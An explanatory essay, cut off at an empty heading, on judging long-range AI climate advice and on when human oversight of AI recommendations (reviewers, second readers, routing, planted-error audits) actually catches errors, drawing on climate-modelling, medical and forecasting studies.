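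People who run a fund that pays for one town's flood defences cannot observe what the money would have done in another town. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, and its results could not be compared with those on an identical, unsprayed Earth. The nearest natural test is the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo, which cooled the world by about half a degree for a year or two, but one eruption is a poor guide to the effects of decades of continuous spraying.

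Past data can't substitute for the missing results. An AI climate model may reproduce thousands of days of data since 1979, but those days contain a single global warming trend, so getting the trend right counts as only one success. People who need such advice have to test something related to it instead.

### Testing in a warmer simulated climate

A developer can train an AI model on a simulation of one climate and test it on a simulation of a warmer one. Beucler, Gentine and colleagues (2021), in *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning*, did this for the formulas that stand in for processes smaller than a climate model's grid boxes. The researchers trained neural networks to predict how storms, radiation and turbulence heat and moisten a column of air. The training data came from a simulated ocean-covered planet 4 °C colder than a reference climate, and the test data from one 4 °C warmer than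 the reference. These are the mean squared errors, in W² m⁻⁴:

| Model trained in the cold climate | Error in the cold climate | Error in the warm climate |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 288 | 759 |
| Neural network, ordinary inputs | 172 | 2,167 |
| Neural network, transformed inputs | 169 | 422 |

In the cold climate the two networks were almost equally good, and both beat the linear regression. In the warm climate the ordinary network was by far the worst of the three. The transformed network's error there came close to 362, the error of an ordinary network trained in the warm climate.

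The transformations use known physics. Air can hold about 7 per cent more water vapour for each degree of warming, so air 8 °C warmer can hold about 70 per cent more, an amount often far beyond anything in the training data. Beucler and colleagues replaced the amount of water vapour with relative humidity, the share of the maximum that the air holds, because its range hardly changes as the climate warms. They also replaced temperature with a measure of how strongly air rises from the surface, and adjusted the heat carried by evaporation for the dryness of the air.

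Preparing a network for one kind of change doesn't prepare it for others. A transformed network trained on the warm ocean planet had an error of 1,241 on an equally warm planet with continents, compared with 507 for linear regression. The tests also used fixed surface temperatures and scored each prediction separately, without running the networks inside a climate model, where errors can build up. The correct answers came from simulations, so a network that passes may have learned the simulations' mistakes.

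Leakage can weaken a warm-climate test too, if the developer used the warm climate to design the model. Beucler's team chose their transformations by testing a smaller jump, from the cold climate to the reference one, and kept the warmest climate for the final test. *Examining Fast Radiatively Driven Responses Using Machine-Learning Weather Emulators* (2026) describes an AI model whose developers chose some settings by its response to quadrupled carbon dioxide. They did not use half, double or eight times the normal level for training or tuning, so those levels are cleaner tests. Eight times is the hardest test because it is furthest outside the tuning range. *CERA* (2025) proposes a method that learns suitable transformations from data. It needs the warmer climate's temperatures and humidity, which must come from a simulation or an estimate, but not the correct outputs for that climate.

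The broadest test of whole AI models so far is the AI Model Intercomparison Project (AIMIP). *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models from six groups. The rules called for training on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2014 and reserving 2015 to 2024 for testing. The organizers supplied the sea-surface temperatures and sea ice, and each model simulated the atmosphere above them. Most of the AI models matched the average historical climate better than GFDL-CM4, a physics-based model, partly because the results were compared against ERA5, the data the AI models were trained on.

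The groups then ran their models with the sea surface 2 °C and 4 °C warmer everywhere. Physics-based models predict that land will warm more than the ocean. The hybrid model NeuralGCM and the purely neural network model DLESyM roughly reproduced this. In two others, land warmed, but not more than the ocean. The remaining three, ACE2.1-ERA5, cBottle-1.3 and MD-1.5, implausibly simulated cooling over land.

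Accuracy on the historical climate did not show which models would fail. *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues, 2026) gives each model's average temperature error for 1979 to 2014. ACE2.1-ERA5 and cBottle-1.3 were each only 0.09 °C too warm, while DLESyM was 0.19 °C too cold. Errors in the later decade gave some warning, since ACE2.1-ERA5 was 0.60 °C too cold and NeuralGCM only 0.08 °C. But DLESyM was 0.40 °C too cold, even though its training data included part of that decade. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) concludes that success on the historical climate is necessary but not sufficient for a credible climate model.

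The design of the test may explain some of the failures. Several models fill in a constant "sea-surface temperature" over land, and this value did not change when the oceans warmed. AIMIP also barred the models from using carbon dioxide as an input, because a network can use its steady rise to infer the date and memorize when each El Niño happened. A similar version of ACE that used carbon dioxide had captured the historical warming trend. The sea wall engineer should not rely on the versions that cooled the land, but a redesigned version could be worth testing.

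### Predictions that mature sooner

A projection for the 2080s also implies what should happen in the 2030s, so an engineer can write down those earlier predictions now and check them as the years pass. Physics-based climate models already have a record of this kind. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather et al., 2020) examined 17 global temperature projections published between 1970 and 2007. Ten were consistent with what happened later. The number rose to 14 after the researchers allowed for differences between assumed and actual emissions and other influences on the climate.

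Early results are often too similar to separate the projections that matter. Suppose two models both have the sea rising at 5 mm a year today. In one the rate stays constant, and in the other it increases by 0.2 mm a year every year. The rise after *t* years, in millimetres, is

5*t* for the first and 5*t* + 0.1*t*² for the second.

The models' sea-level predictions differ by 36 cm after 60 years, which could change how high the wall needs to be. The difference after ten years is only 1 cm, less than the sea level at one harbour can vary from year to year. The engineer would do better to also check each model's predictions for the processes that cause the difference, such as how fast particular glaciers are losing ice.

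The seasons provide a faster test, because the weather shifts from cold to warm every year. In *No Epoch Like the Present*, Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model that copes with this shift also copes with climate change. They trained up to 200 small neural networks to predict monthly rainfall and ran two tests. In the first, the networks learned from the cooler season and predicted the warmer one. In the second, they learned from 1979 to 1988 and predicted 2019 to 2025. In three of four regions, network designs that did better on the first test also tended to do better on the second.

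This helps a buyer choose between models, but it doesn't show how wrong the best one will be in the 2080s. The relationship was also unreliable where climate change had shifted conditions much less than the seasons do.

Some seasons are harder to predict than others, so in a second experiment Stanley-Clamp and colleagues compared each model with one trained on the season being tested:

relative error = error of the model from another season / error of the model from the same season.

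A model's relative error in a new season is its average error there divided by that of a model trained on that season. Across 336 trained models of small-scale atmospheric processes, relative error generally grew as the new season became less like the training season. For one task, predicting radiation at the surface, a simple physical formula with 38 adjustable numbers was the most robust to a change of season. But it was the least accurate in the season it was fitted to, so a user who tested only in familiar conditions would have rejected it.

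Models can also be tested on the distant past. *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (2026) tests an AI ocean model on the mid-Holocene, about 6,000 years ago. The paper describes this as a new case within the range of familiar conditions, so passing the test would not show that the model would work for a much hotter ocean.

### Advice that is easier to check than to produce

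Some advice is hard to find but easy to check. An AI system might search millions of combinations of walls, gates and pumps and propose one that protects a city for half the usual price. Engineers could never search that many, but they can test the proposed plan in an ordinary hydraulic model, send surveyors to the sites and ask builders for quotes. It then doesn't matter how the system found the plan.

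These checks cover only part of the advice. Engineers can use the hydraulic model to check whether the plan would survive a 1.5 m surge, but not whether the 2080s will bring a 2 m one. They also cannot easily check that the system has found the best plan, because a better one may be among the millions they never see. If the system chose its plan using its own climate projection, they should test the plan with other projections too.

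### When agreement is evidence

When nobody can check a prediction in time, people often ask whether several models agree on it. Suppose three models each have an 80 per cent chance of correctly predicting whether a region will become drier. If their errors are independent, all three will predict drying 51.2 per cent of the time if the region is going to dry and 0.8 per cent of the time if it isn't. Their agreement therefore favours drying by 64 to 1, while one model alone favours it by 4 to 1. But if there is a 30 per cent chance that the three share flaws that make them always give the same prediction, the odds fall to about 9 to 1.

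In *When Climate Models Agree*, the philosopher Wendy Parker (2011) examined this reasoning for physics-based climate models. She pointed out that a prediction the models agree on is likely to be true if at least one of them is likely to be right about it. Scientists can't assume this, because the available models are the ones research centres happened to build, and they can leave out the same poorly understood processes. She concluded that agreement alone did not justify much more confidence in predictions about future climate.

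Climate models share a causal core, in which greenhouse gases trap heat, but differ in many other assumptions. Separate observations support the core and many of those assumptions. In *Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue*, Elisabeth Lloyd (2015) argues that if such models all reproduce the observed warming, this supports the core.

The two positions are largely compatible. Parker's criticism applies most strongly when scientists have only the models' outputs, while Lloyd also relies on evidence for the models' parts. People can see the outputs of a purely neural climate model but can't easily identify a causal core in it, so most of the support Lloyd describes is missing. A hybrid such as NeuralGCM keeps some of that support.

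AIMIP shows that agreement between AI models can be misleading. Landsberg and colleagues compared five of its AI models with five physics-based ones. For monthly land temperature, the variance between the AI models was 0.73 K² (a typical difference from their average of about 0.9 °C), compared with 2.18 K² (about 1.5 °C) between the physics-based models. The researchers think the AI models agreed more closely because they had all learned the same seasonal cycle from ERA5. When the sea surface was 2 °C warmer, the variance between the AI models nearly doubled, to 1.42 K². This estimate is rough, ranging from 0.78 to 1.70 K² when the researchers resampled the months and left out one model at a time.

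The physics-based models' disagreement was also an imperfect measure of uncertainty. Their range was too wide compared with ERA5, while the AI models' range was somewhat too narrow. The hottest 1 per cent of months were over 1 °C hotter on average in the physics-based models than in the AI models, so a city that relied on the AI models alone could prepare for too little heat.

In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, Jonah Schupbach (2018) argues that a new method adds support for a result if it rules out another explanation for the agreement so far. If five AI models agree and all learned from ERA5, a sixth trained on the same data does little to rule out a fault in ERA5, but tide gauges or ancient shorelines could. Sherwood and colleagues (2020) estimated that if carbon dioxide doubled, the world would eventually warm by a likely 2.6 to 3.9 °C. They combined evidence from the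 physics of clouds and other processes, the warming since the nineteenth century, and climates of the distant past, and one mistake is unlikely to affect all three in the same way.

### Flood and fire scores for individual homes

Millions of Americans have seen long-range climate advice while looking for a house. Companies such as First Street estimate the chance that a particular home will flood or burn over the coming decades, and property websites have shown the results as simple scores. A family may buy one home in 20 years, so it can't learn from experience whether the scores are reliable.

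In *National-Scale Flood Hazard Data Unfit for Urban Risk Management*, Schubert, Mach and Sanders (2024) compared First Street's flood data for Los Angeles County with their own model, which includes storm drains in more detail. In individual cities, the two models' estimates of the people and property at risk differed by factors of 4 to 18. Across the county, the models had about a one in four chance of agreeing on which properties were at risk. The researchers were testing a rival to their own model, and disagreement alone doesn't prove which is wrong. But a buyer who treats either model's score for one house as fact is taking a large risk.

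Investors also face advice whose results they cannot check in time. *Let's get physical* (Hain, Kölbel and Leippold, 2022) compared six sets of scores for companies' exposure to physical climate risks. The scores differed substantially, even when they came from similar methods.

The property website Zillow added First Street's scores to its US listings in 2024 and removed them in November 2025, leaving a link to First Street's site. Estate agents had complained that the scores were hurting sales, and the California Regional Multiple Listing Service, which supplies listings, questioned their accuracy. It doubted the high flood probabilities for neighbourhoods that had not flooded for 40 or 50 years.

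Decades without a flood are weak evidence against a moderate flood-risk score but strong evidence against a very high one. A home with a 1 per cent chance of flooding each year has a 67 per cent chance of staying dry for 40 years, but at 10 per cent a year that chance falls to 1.5 per cent. If a home has been dry for 40 years and a score of 10 per cent is still right, something has probably changed, such as the climate or the drains, and the company should be able to identify it.

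First Street replied that its maps had given its two highest risk ratings to more than 90 per cent of the homes that burned in the Los Angeles fires of January 2025. That figure alone does not show that the ratings were informative, because a map that gave every home in the region the highest rating would have scored 100 per cent. A fairer test would also count the homes with high ratings that did not burn. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 burned homes had high ratings. If 100,000 homes in the region had high ratings and 400,000 had low ones, then 9 per cent of the first group burned and 0.25 per cent of the second, so the ratings were very informative. If 450,000 had high ratings and 50,000 had low ones, then 2 per cent of each group burned and the ratings were useless. Even the first result would come from only one outbreak of fires, and would not test the company's projections for 2050.

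Hiding flood scores doesn't remove the flood risk. *Expecting Climate Change* (Fairweather and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on the property website Redfin in which buyers who saw flood scores shifted towards safer homes. Accurate scores could protect buyers, but a wrong score costs the seller money. A website could show the range of results from several models, with the date and a way for owners to correct facts about the building. A buyer who sees a high score can check the height of the ground floor, ask neighbours about past floods and get an insurance quote before making an offer. A low quote is only partly independent evidence, since the insurer may use a similar model, and the quote usually covers a single year.

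### Language models that summarize the evidence

Officials can also ask a chatbot what climate research implies for their decision. This is appealing because nobody can read all the research. *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments* (Al Khourdajie, 2025) reports that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses the evidence for governments, cited a number of studies equal to 60 per cent of the indexed climate literature in its first assessment and about 15 per cent in its sixth. Some of the drop may reflect careful selection, but important findings could also get lost.

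Accurate summaries must preserve uncertainty as well as facts. The IPCC labels many of its findings with a confidence level, such as "medium". In *ClimateX*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2023) collected 8,094 of these statements, removed the labels and asked language models to supply them. The best model chose the correct label 47 per cent of the time, and the models consistently overstated confidence in findings that experts had rated low or medium. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) examined 4,900 summaries by ten models. The models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as human ones to make broader claims than the research supported.

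Those models are now old, and newer ones may do better. An office can repeat the test on its own chatbot in an afternoon by comparing 50 summaries with the original passages. In a long report, it should check every claim that could change the decision and a random sample of the rest. If 10 of 200 claims are wrong, checking 30 at random has an 81 per cent chance of finding at least one error. But it has only a 15 per cent chance of finding any particular error, including one that would change the decision.

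Checking individual claims won't reveal a study that the chatbot left out. Al Khourdajie also warns that current tools can't judge the quality of studies or weigh conflicting findings as the IPCC's experts must. He proposes using AI for narrower steps, such as searching for papers, picking out the relevant ones and mapping the topics they cover, while experts set the questions and interpret the results.

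A program's sorting of papers is much easier to check than its conclusions about the climate. Suppose a program rejects 80,000 papers as irrelevant, and experts read a random 1,000 of them and find five that it should have kept. The program has probably rejected about 400 relevant papers, though the number could plausibly be anywhere from about 130 to 930. Before anyone writes a chapter, the experts can decide whether to adjust the program.

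Al Khourdajie describes two roles the IPCC could take. As a "producer" it would develop AI tools itself, and as an "assessor" it would judge AI-based analyses that others had published. A producer can run checks like the one above before relying on a tool, but an assessor can repeat outside researchers' work only if they disclose enough about it. When he wrote, the IPCC was planning a workshop on whether to use AI in its assessments, and with what safeguards.

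Outside researchers already publish work of this kind. *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (Galaz, Schewenius et al., 2025) combines expert discussions with an AI-supported review of more than 8,500 publications, and names the language model used to analyse them. It concludes that AI can improve environmental decisions. Google DeepMind paid for part of the work and employed two of the contributors, so an assessor would have good reason to repeat the classification on a sample of the publications.

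Policy advice is even harder to check because it depends on values as well as evidence. Whether to attempt solar geoengineering, for example, depends partly on how to weigh cooler summers in one country against a risk of weaker rains in another. No later observation could show that a chatbot had weighed them correctly. An official can ask it for the strongest arguments on each side and check the facts in them, but people accountable to the public should decide how much each consideration counts.

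### Deciding when the evidence is weak

The cost-loss rule needs a probability, and none of these substitutes gives the engineer one for the 2080s that she can fully trust. She can still choose a wall that would do tolerably well whichever model turns out to be right. Suppose the total costs, including flood damage, are as follows, in millions:

| Option | Low sea-level rise | Medium rise | High rise |
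|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 40 | 120 | 400 |
| High wall | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Low wall that engineers can raise later | 60 | 130 | 170 |

The regret of an option is how much more it costs than the cheapest option for the same sea-level rise. The low wall's largest regret is 250 million, if the sea rises a lot, and the high wall's is 110 million, if it rises little. The extendable wall is never the cheapest, but its regret never exceeds 20 million, so it is a good choice if she doesn't know which projection to believe.

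Under this rule, one absurd projection can determine the answer. A model that predicted a 10 m rise, for example, would make all three walls look terrible. The engineer has to decide which models are credible enough to include, and tests like AIMIP's can help her exclude some. She shouldn't exclude a model merely because its projection differs from the others, especially if the others were all trained on the same data.

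The extendable wall also lets her use evidence that arrives after it is built. Under London's plan for the Thames estuary, officials monitor sea level and other indicators and revise the timing of later defences accordingly. The town has to begin each step early enough to finish it in time. If raising the wall takes 15 years and the sea could rise by 15 mm a year, work must start while the wall still has at least 22.5 cm of spare height.

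Some steps are easier to reverse than others. An adaptation fund can pay for drains and warning systems in several towns before it commits to moving one of them inland. Particles sprayed for solar geoengineering would fall out of the upper atmosphere within a year or two of the last flight. But if the spraying had offset a degree of warming, most of that warming would return within a decade or two, so a large programme would be much harder to stop safely than a small one.

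An opaque system can still be useful for such decisions if people treat its output as a proposal. It can search for wall designs, find towns that a fund has overlooked or suggest where spraying might do the least harm to rainfall. Engineers and scientists can test these proposals with physics-based models and reject the ones that fail. If the only evidence for a proposal comes from the system that produced it, decision-makers should wait for other evidence or choose a step they can undo.

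## Human oversight that can catch errors

Engineers can reject an AI system's design for a sea wall because they have months to examine it and a hydraulic model to test it with. Many people who supervise opaque systems have neither. Suppose an AI system advises the night engineer at a dam to keep the gates closed. She can't follow how the system reached this advice, so she can only compare it with other evidence, such as an upstream gauge reading.

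Suppose the system gives the wrong advice in 50 of 1,000 cases. The gauge contradicts it in 40 of those 50, but also in 95 of the 950 cases where the advice is right. So when the two disagree, the system is wrong in only 40 of 135 cases, or about 30 per cent. If the engineer always followed the gauge, she would make 105 errors, compared with 50 if she always followed the system. If she phoned the next dam upstream whenever the two disagreed, and then reached the right answer 90 per cent of the time, she would make about 24.

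In general, let *e* be the system's error rate, *d* the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer corrects and *f* the share of right ones that she spoils. The error rate with a reviewer is

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*,

which is lower than *e* only if

*d*/*f* > (1 − *e*)/*e*.

For a system that is wrong 5 per cent of the time, the right-hand side is 19. Always siding with the gauge gives a ratio of 8 (0.8/0.1), which is too low, but phoning first gives 72 (0.72/0.01). For a system that is wrong 1 per cent of the time, the reviewer needs a ratio above 99, so a more accurate system is harder to improve on. The threshold is lower if the system's mistakes do more harm than the reviewer's. If a missed flood does ten times as much harm as a needless release of water, the threshold falls from 19 to 1.9.

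To reach such a ratio, the engineer needs independent information. If she and the AI system both rely on the upstream gauge and it jams, they will agree on the wrong river level. She also needs the competence to interpret a disagreement and time for the phone call. She needs the authority to open the gates without first persuading a manager that a system with a 95 per cent success rate is wrong tonight. She must also tend to make mistakes in different cases from the system. If both underestimate melting snow, she will fail to catch the system's worst errors every spring.

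### Whether people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reported differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI (*g* = −0.23).

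The result depended on who was better to begin with. Where people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI was more accurate, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). In one group of experiments, the researchers kept the interface and the AI's accuracy the same and changed only the task:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
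|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

People raised accuracy in identifying birds from the AI's 73 per cent to 90 per cent, so they must have corrected at least 63 per cent of its mistakes. With hotel reviews, they introduced more errors than they corrected. Vaccaro and her colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

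Institutions usually adopt an opaque system because it is more accurate than their staff, but in experiments, human reviewers tended to lower accuracy in that situation. This is a problem for anyone who relies on human review to make such a system safe. However, the experiments varied widely and measured average performance. A reviewer who slightly lowers the average could still be worth having if she catches a rare mistake that would flood a town.

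In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeat the earlier analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the data. Almost none of the 420 papers were in the earlier analysis, and the pattern is the same. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also included AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35).

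People and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task. Studies in which the AI gave explanations also showed larger gains over people alone, although the 2024 analysis had found no such effect. Both findings come from comparing different studies, so other differences between those studies may explain them. The researchers also checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process.

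People using an AI system can perform much worse than the system does alone. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 50 doctors assessed difficult written cases and half of the doctors could consult GPT-4. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. GPT-4 is now an old model, and the trial did not establish why the doctors failed to benefit from it. They may have asked poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

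### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias can make people accept a wrong recommendation or miss a problem because no alarm alerted them to it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews medical experiments on both kinds of error.

In the first, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build confidence, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 80 to 20 per cent. Among very experienced readers, it fell less, but still dropped from 82 to 46 per cent.

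Taib and colleagues studied what happens when AI fails to flag a cancer. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71 per cent without the AI and 39 per cent with it. The images were the same both times, so the absence of a prompt seems to have reassured the readers.

Neither experiment shows how often this happens in a real clinic, where AI makes fewer mistakes and patients' lives depend on the answer. But people may not get better at catching errors when there are fewer of them. In a 2005 laboratory study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered pictures missed 7 per cent of targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one picture in 100 did. A reviewer who sees one bad recommendation a month may therefore miss a larger share of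 them than the radiologists did.

Automation bias is also not purely a reaction to machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that people defer more when advice is harder to check, as opaque advice usually is.

Warning people about the problem may not be enough. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

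Doctors with the flawed recommendations scored 14 percentage points lower after statistical adjustment. If the whole loss came from the three flawed cases, it averaged 28 points on each. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT at all, so the effect on those who did was probably larger. The trial had no untrained group and no group without AI, so it can't show whether the course helped or whether flawed advice was worse than none.

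A warning about the particular case looks more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training worked through six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, whose advice again contained errors in three. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, showing how accurate three other language models judged the advice to be. This group scored 7.6 points higher, though the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The traffic light gave doctors a second source of evidence while they were working on each case, but it would fail whenever all four models made the same mistake.

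### Losing the skill to check

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which are often the hardest. The operator must also take over when the automation fails, typically in unusual conditions and after months of watching it work. By then the operator's skills have faded from lack of practice, but the situation demands more skill than routine operation does. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems, which need human help least often, may need the greatest investment in training.

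The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI software can draw a box around anything suspicious on the screen. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had begun to use such software routinely. They compared procedures done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Sánchez reports that the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after.

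That is six fewer patients in every 100, and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as age and sex. But they did not assign doctors or patients at random, and the mix of patients may have changed in other ways between the two periods. The drop is a warning sign, but AI may not have caused it.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3 per cent of procedures before they had the software and 27.2 per cent after it was taken away. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9 to 36.3 per cent, but most of that rise disappeared once the analysis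 allowed for differences between the doctors, some of whom did few procedures in the last phase.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using the software. Their study was also too small to rule out a real loss. For the experienced doctors, its margin of error includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study.

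The Polish situation is more relevant to oversight because a reviewer works beside the system every day. Even if her skill fades only while she is using the system, that is when she needs it to catch errors. Sánchez proposes that hospitals schedule some procedures without AI and track the results, but nobody has yet worked out how many procedures this would require.

### What hurricane specialists do when models conflict

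Specialists at the National Hurricane Center meet several of the conditions for useful oversight. Dan Brown told AFP, in The Straits Times, that individual models can "wildly flip their tracks or intensity projections from cycle to cycle". The specialists judge which models best represent the current storm and blend those. They also look at live satellite images and aircraft measurements, which can show that a storm's structure has changed since a model run began.

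When a model suddenly changes its track, specialists often move the official forecast only part of the way. Suppose a trusted model shifts its landfall 200 km east and the specialist moves the official track 100 km. If the next run swings back and she again moves the track halfway, to 50 km east of where it began, the public sees shifts of 100 and 50 km instead of two shifts of 200 km. If the change was real and the next run repeats it, the official track lags, having moved only 150 km. For counties that need many hours to evacuate, this lag may be less harmful than an order that reverses twice in a day.

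Specialists have hours to work between full forecasts, and they can depart from any model because they write the forecast themselves. They find out within days whether they were right. Wallace Hogsett of the centre argues in WLRN's *How AI technology is impacting hurricane forecasting* that it needs such experts more than ever, to evaluate new tools and give the public a coherent account of the risk. He is describing his own colleagues' jobs, but the centre publishes their forecast errors, so outsiders can check how much the experts add.

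Those records are mixed. In 2025 the specialists improved on DeepMind's intensity forecasts in the eastern Pacific, but their Atlantic track forecasts for the first few days would have been better if they had copied DeepMind's. The Atlantic result resembles the one for hotel reviews, where the AI also performed better than the people. Independence is the condition the specialists meet least well, because they see the AI tracks before they settle on their own, and both are based on the same observations.

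### When there are only minutes to decide

A control room can fail to meet most of these conditions at once. On 14 August 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, stopped working soon after 2 pm. According to the US-Canadian task force that investigated, a neighbouring company phoned about a fault on a line the two companies shared, but the operator had seen no alarm and dismissed the report. Staff did not realize the alarms had failed until less than half an hour before the blackout, which cut power to about 50 million people soon after 4 pm.

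The software was conventional, but the mistake resembles that of the breast-screening readers, who treated the absence of a prompt as a sign that nothing was wrong. The operator had independent information from the phone call but did not act on it. Bainbridge had noted 20 years earlier that plant operators liked to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must take over during an emergency has no time to do this.

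Suppose an AI system tells a grid operator to cut power to 80,000 homes within three minutes to prevent a wider failure. His screens use the same sensors as the system, and a detailed simulation takes ten minutes. If he must approve the order, he will probably either accept it unchecked or hesitate until it is too late. Requiring his approval would make him responsible for a decision he had no way to judge.

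People can still exercise judgement in such a system, but they have to do most of it in advance. Months ahead, engineers can decide how much power the AI may cut without approval and which hospitals it must never disconnect. They can test these limits in simulations and install simple relays that cut demand automatically when the grid's frequency drops, whatever the AI recommends. After each intervention, they can review it without time pressure. The operator should still be able to stop the system, but the grid's safety shouldn't depend on the operator doing so within three minutes.

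### Ways to arrange the review

Where people do have time, an institution can ask them to record their own judgement before they see the AI's. This keeps their judgement independent and gives them practice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three designs that made people think before relying on AI advice, including one that asked for their own answer first. Together, these designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people liked them less. Judging first also takes longer, and people may cling to their first answer when the AI's is better.

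Another option is a second reader. If two people each independently catch 70 per cent of the system's errors, together they catch 91 per cent. But if the second reader sees the first one's verdict and adopts it half the time, the pair catches only about 80 per cent, because the second reader independently checks only half the cases that the first one got wrong.

Routing sends human reviewers only the cases that most need them. In the Swedish MASAI trial, where only high-scoring mammograms got a second reader, screening with AI found 80.5 per cent of the cancers in the women it covered, compared with 73.8 per cent for standard double reading. This is good evidence for routing, though the software also marked suspicious areas, which may account for part of the gain.

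The weakness of routing is that nobody may look at the mistakes a system makes with high confidence. If a system handles 8,000 cases alone and sends the rest to staff, the staff can also check a random sample of 160 of those 8,000 cases. If 1 per cent of the system's answers in the 8,000 cases are wrong, staff have an 80 per cent chance of finding at least one error. The sample also gives them practice on routine cases. Otherwise they would see only the hard ones, as Bainbridge warned, and might forget what an ordinary case looks like.

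An institution can test whether its oversight works by occasionally planting a wrong recommendation in reviewers' normal work and recording whether they catch it. A safeguard stops anyone from acting on the planted error. Airport security has long used a version of this method, in which software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. If reviewers catch 26 of 40 planted errors, their observed catch rate is 65 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 78 per cent. The institution can also estimate *f* from the good recommendations that reviewers reject, and then work out whether review reduces errors at all.

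Planted errors have to resemble the system's real ones, which is hard when nobody knows how an opaque system will fail next. They also have to be rare, or reviewers will be more alert during the audit than usual. But the rate at which reviewers overrule the system can't replace the audit because, as Sánchez points out, a rate near zero could mean that they aren't looking or that the system is very good.

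No trial appears to have compared these arrangements directly. A dam operator could reasonably combine them by having engineers make their own judgment before seeing the AI's recommendation on a sample of nights, keeping a colleague on call for disagreements, and planting a few errors each year.

### Oversight as cover for a bad system

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that such policies can do harm. He examined 41 of them and concluded that people mostly can't perform the oversight the policies require. The requirement can then make a poor system look acceptable. An agency can defend a faulty score by saying that an official makes the final decision, then blame that official when the score seriously harms someone.

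Green's argument is strong against oversight that exists only on paper. An official who approves 300 scores a day doesn't help a town that an adaptation fund has wrongly refused. But the argument doesn't show that oversight is always useless. People improved on a machine in the bird experiment and in the hurricane centre's intensity forecasts, and an institution can measure whether its own reviewers do too. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses options ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works.

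A checklist could confirm that the dam has a reviewer, a manual and a stop button, but only an experiment could show that the reviewer catches errors. Green similarly wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review. The remaining disagreement is over what an agency should do without that evidence. Green thinks it should not use the system, and that seems the right default for decisions that can kill people or deny them a benefit.

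### What European law requires

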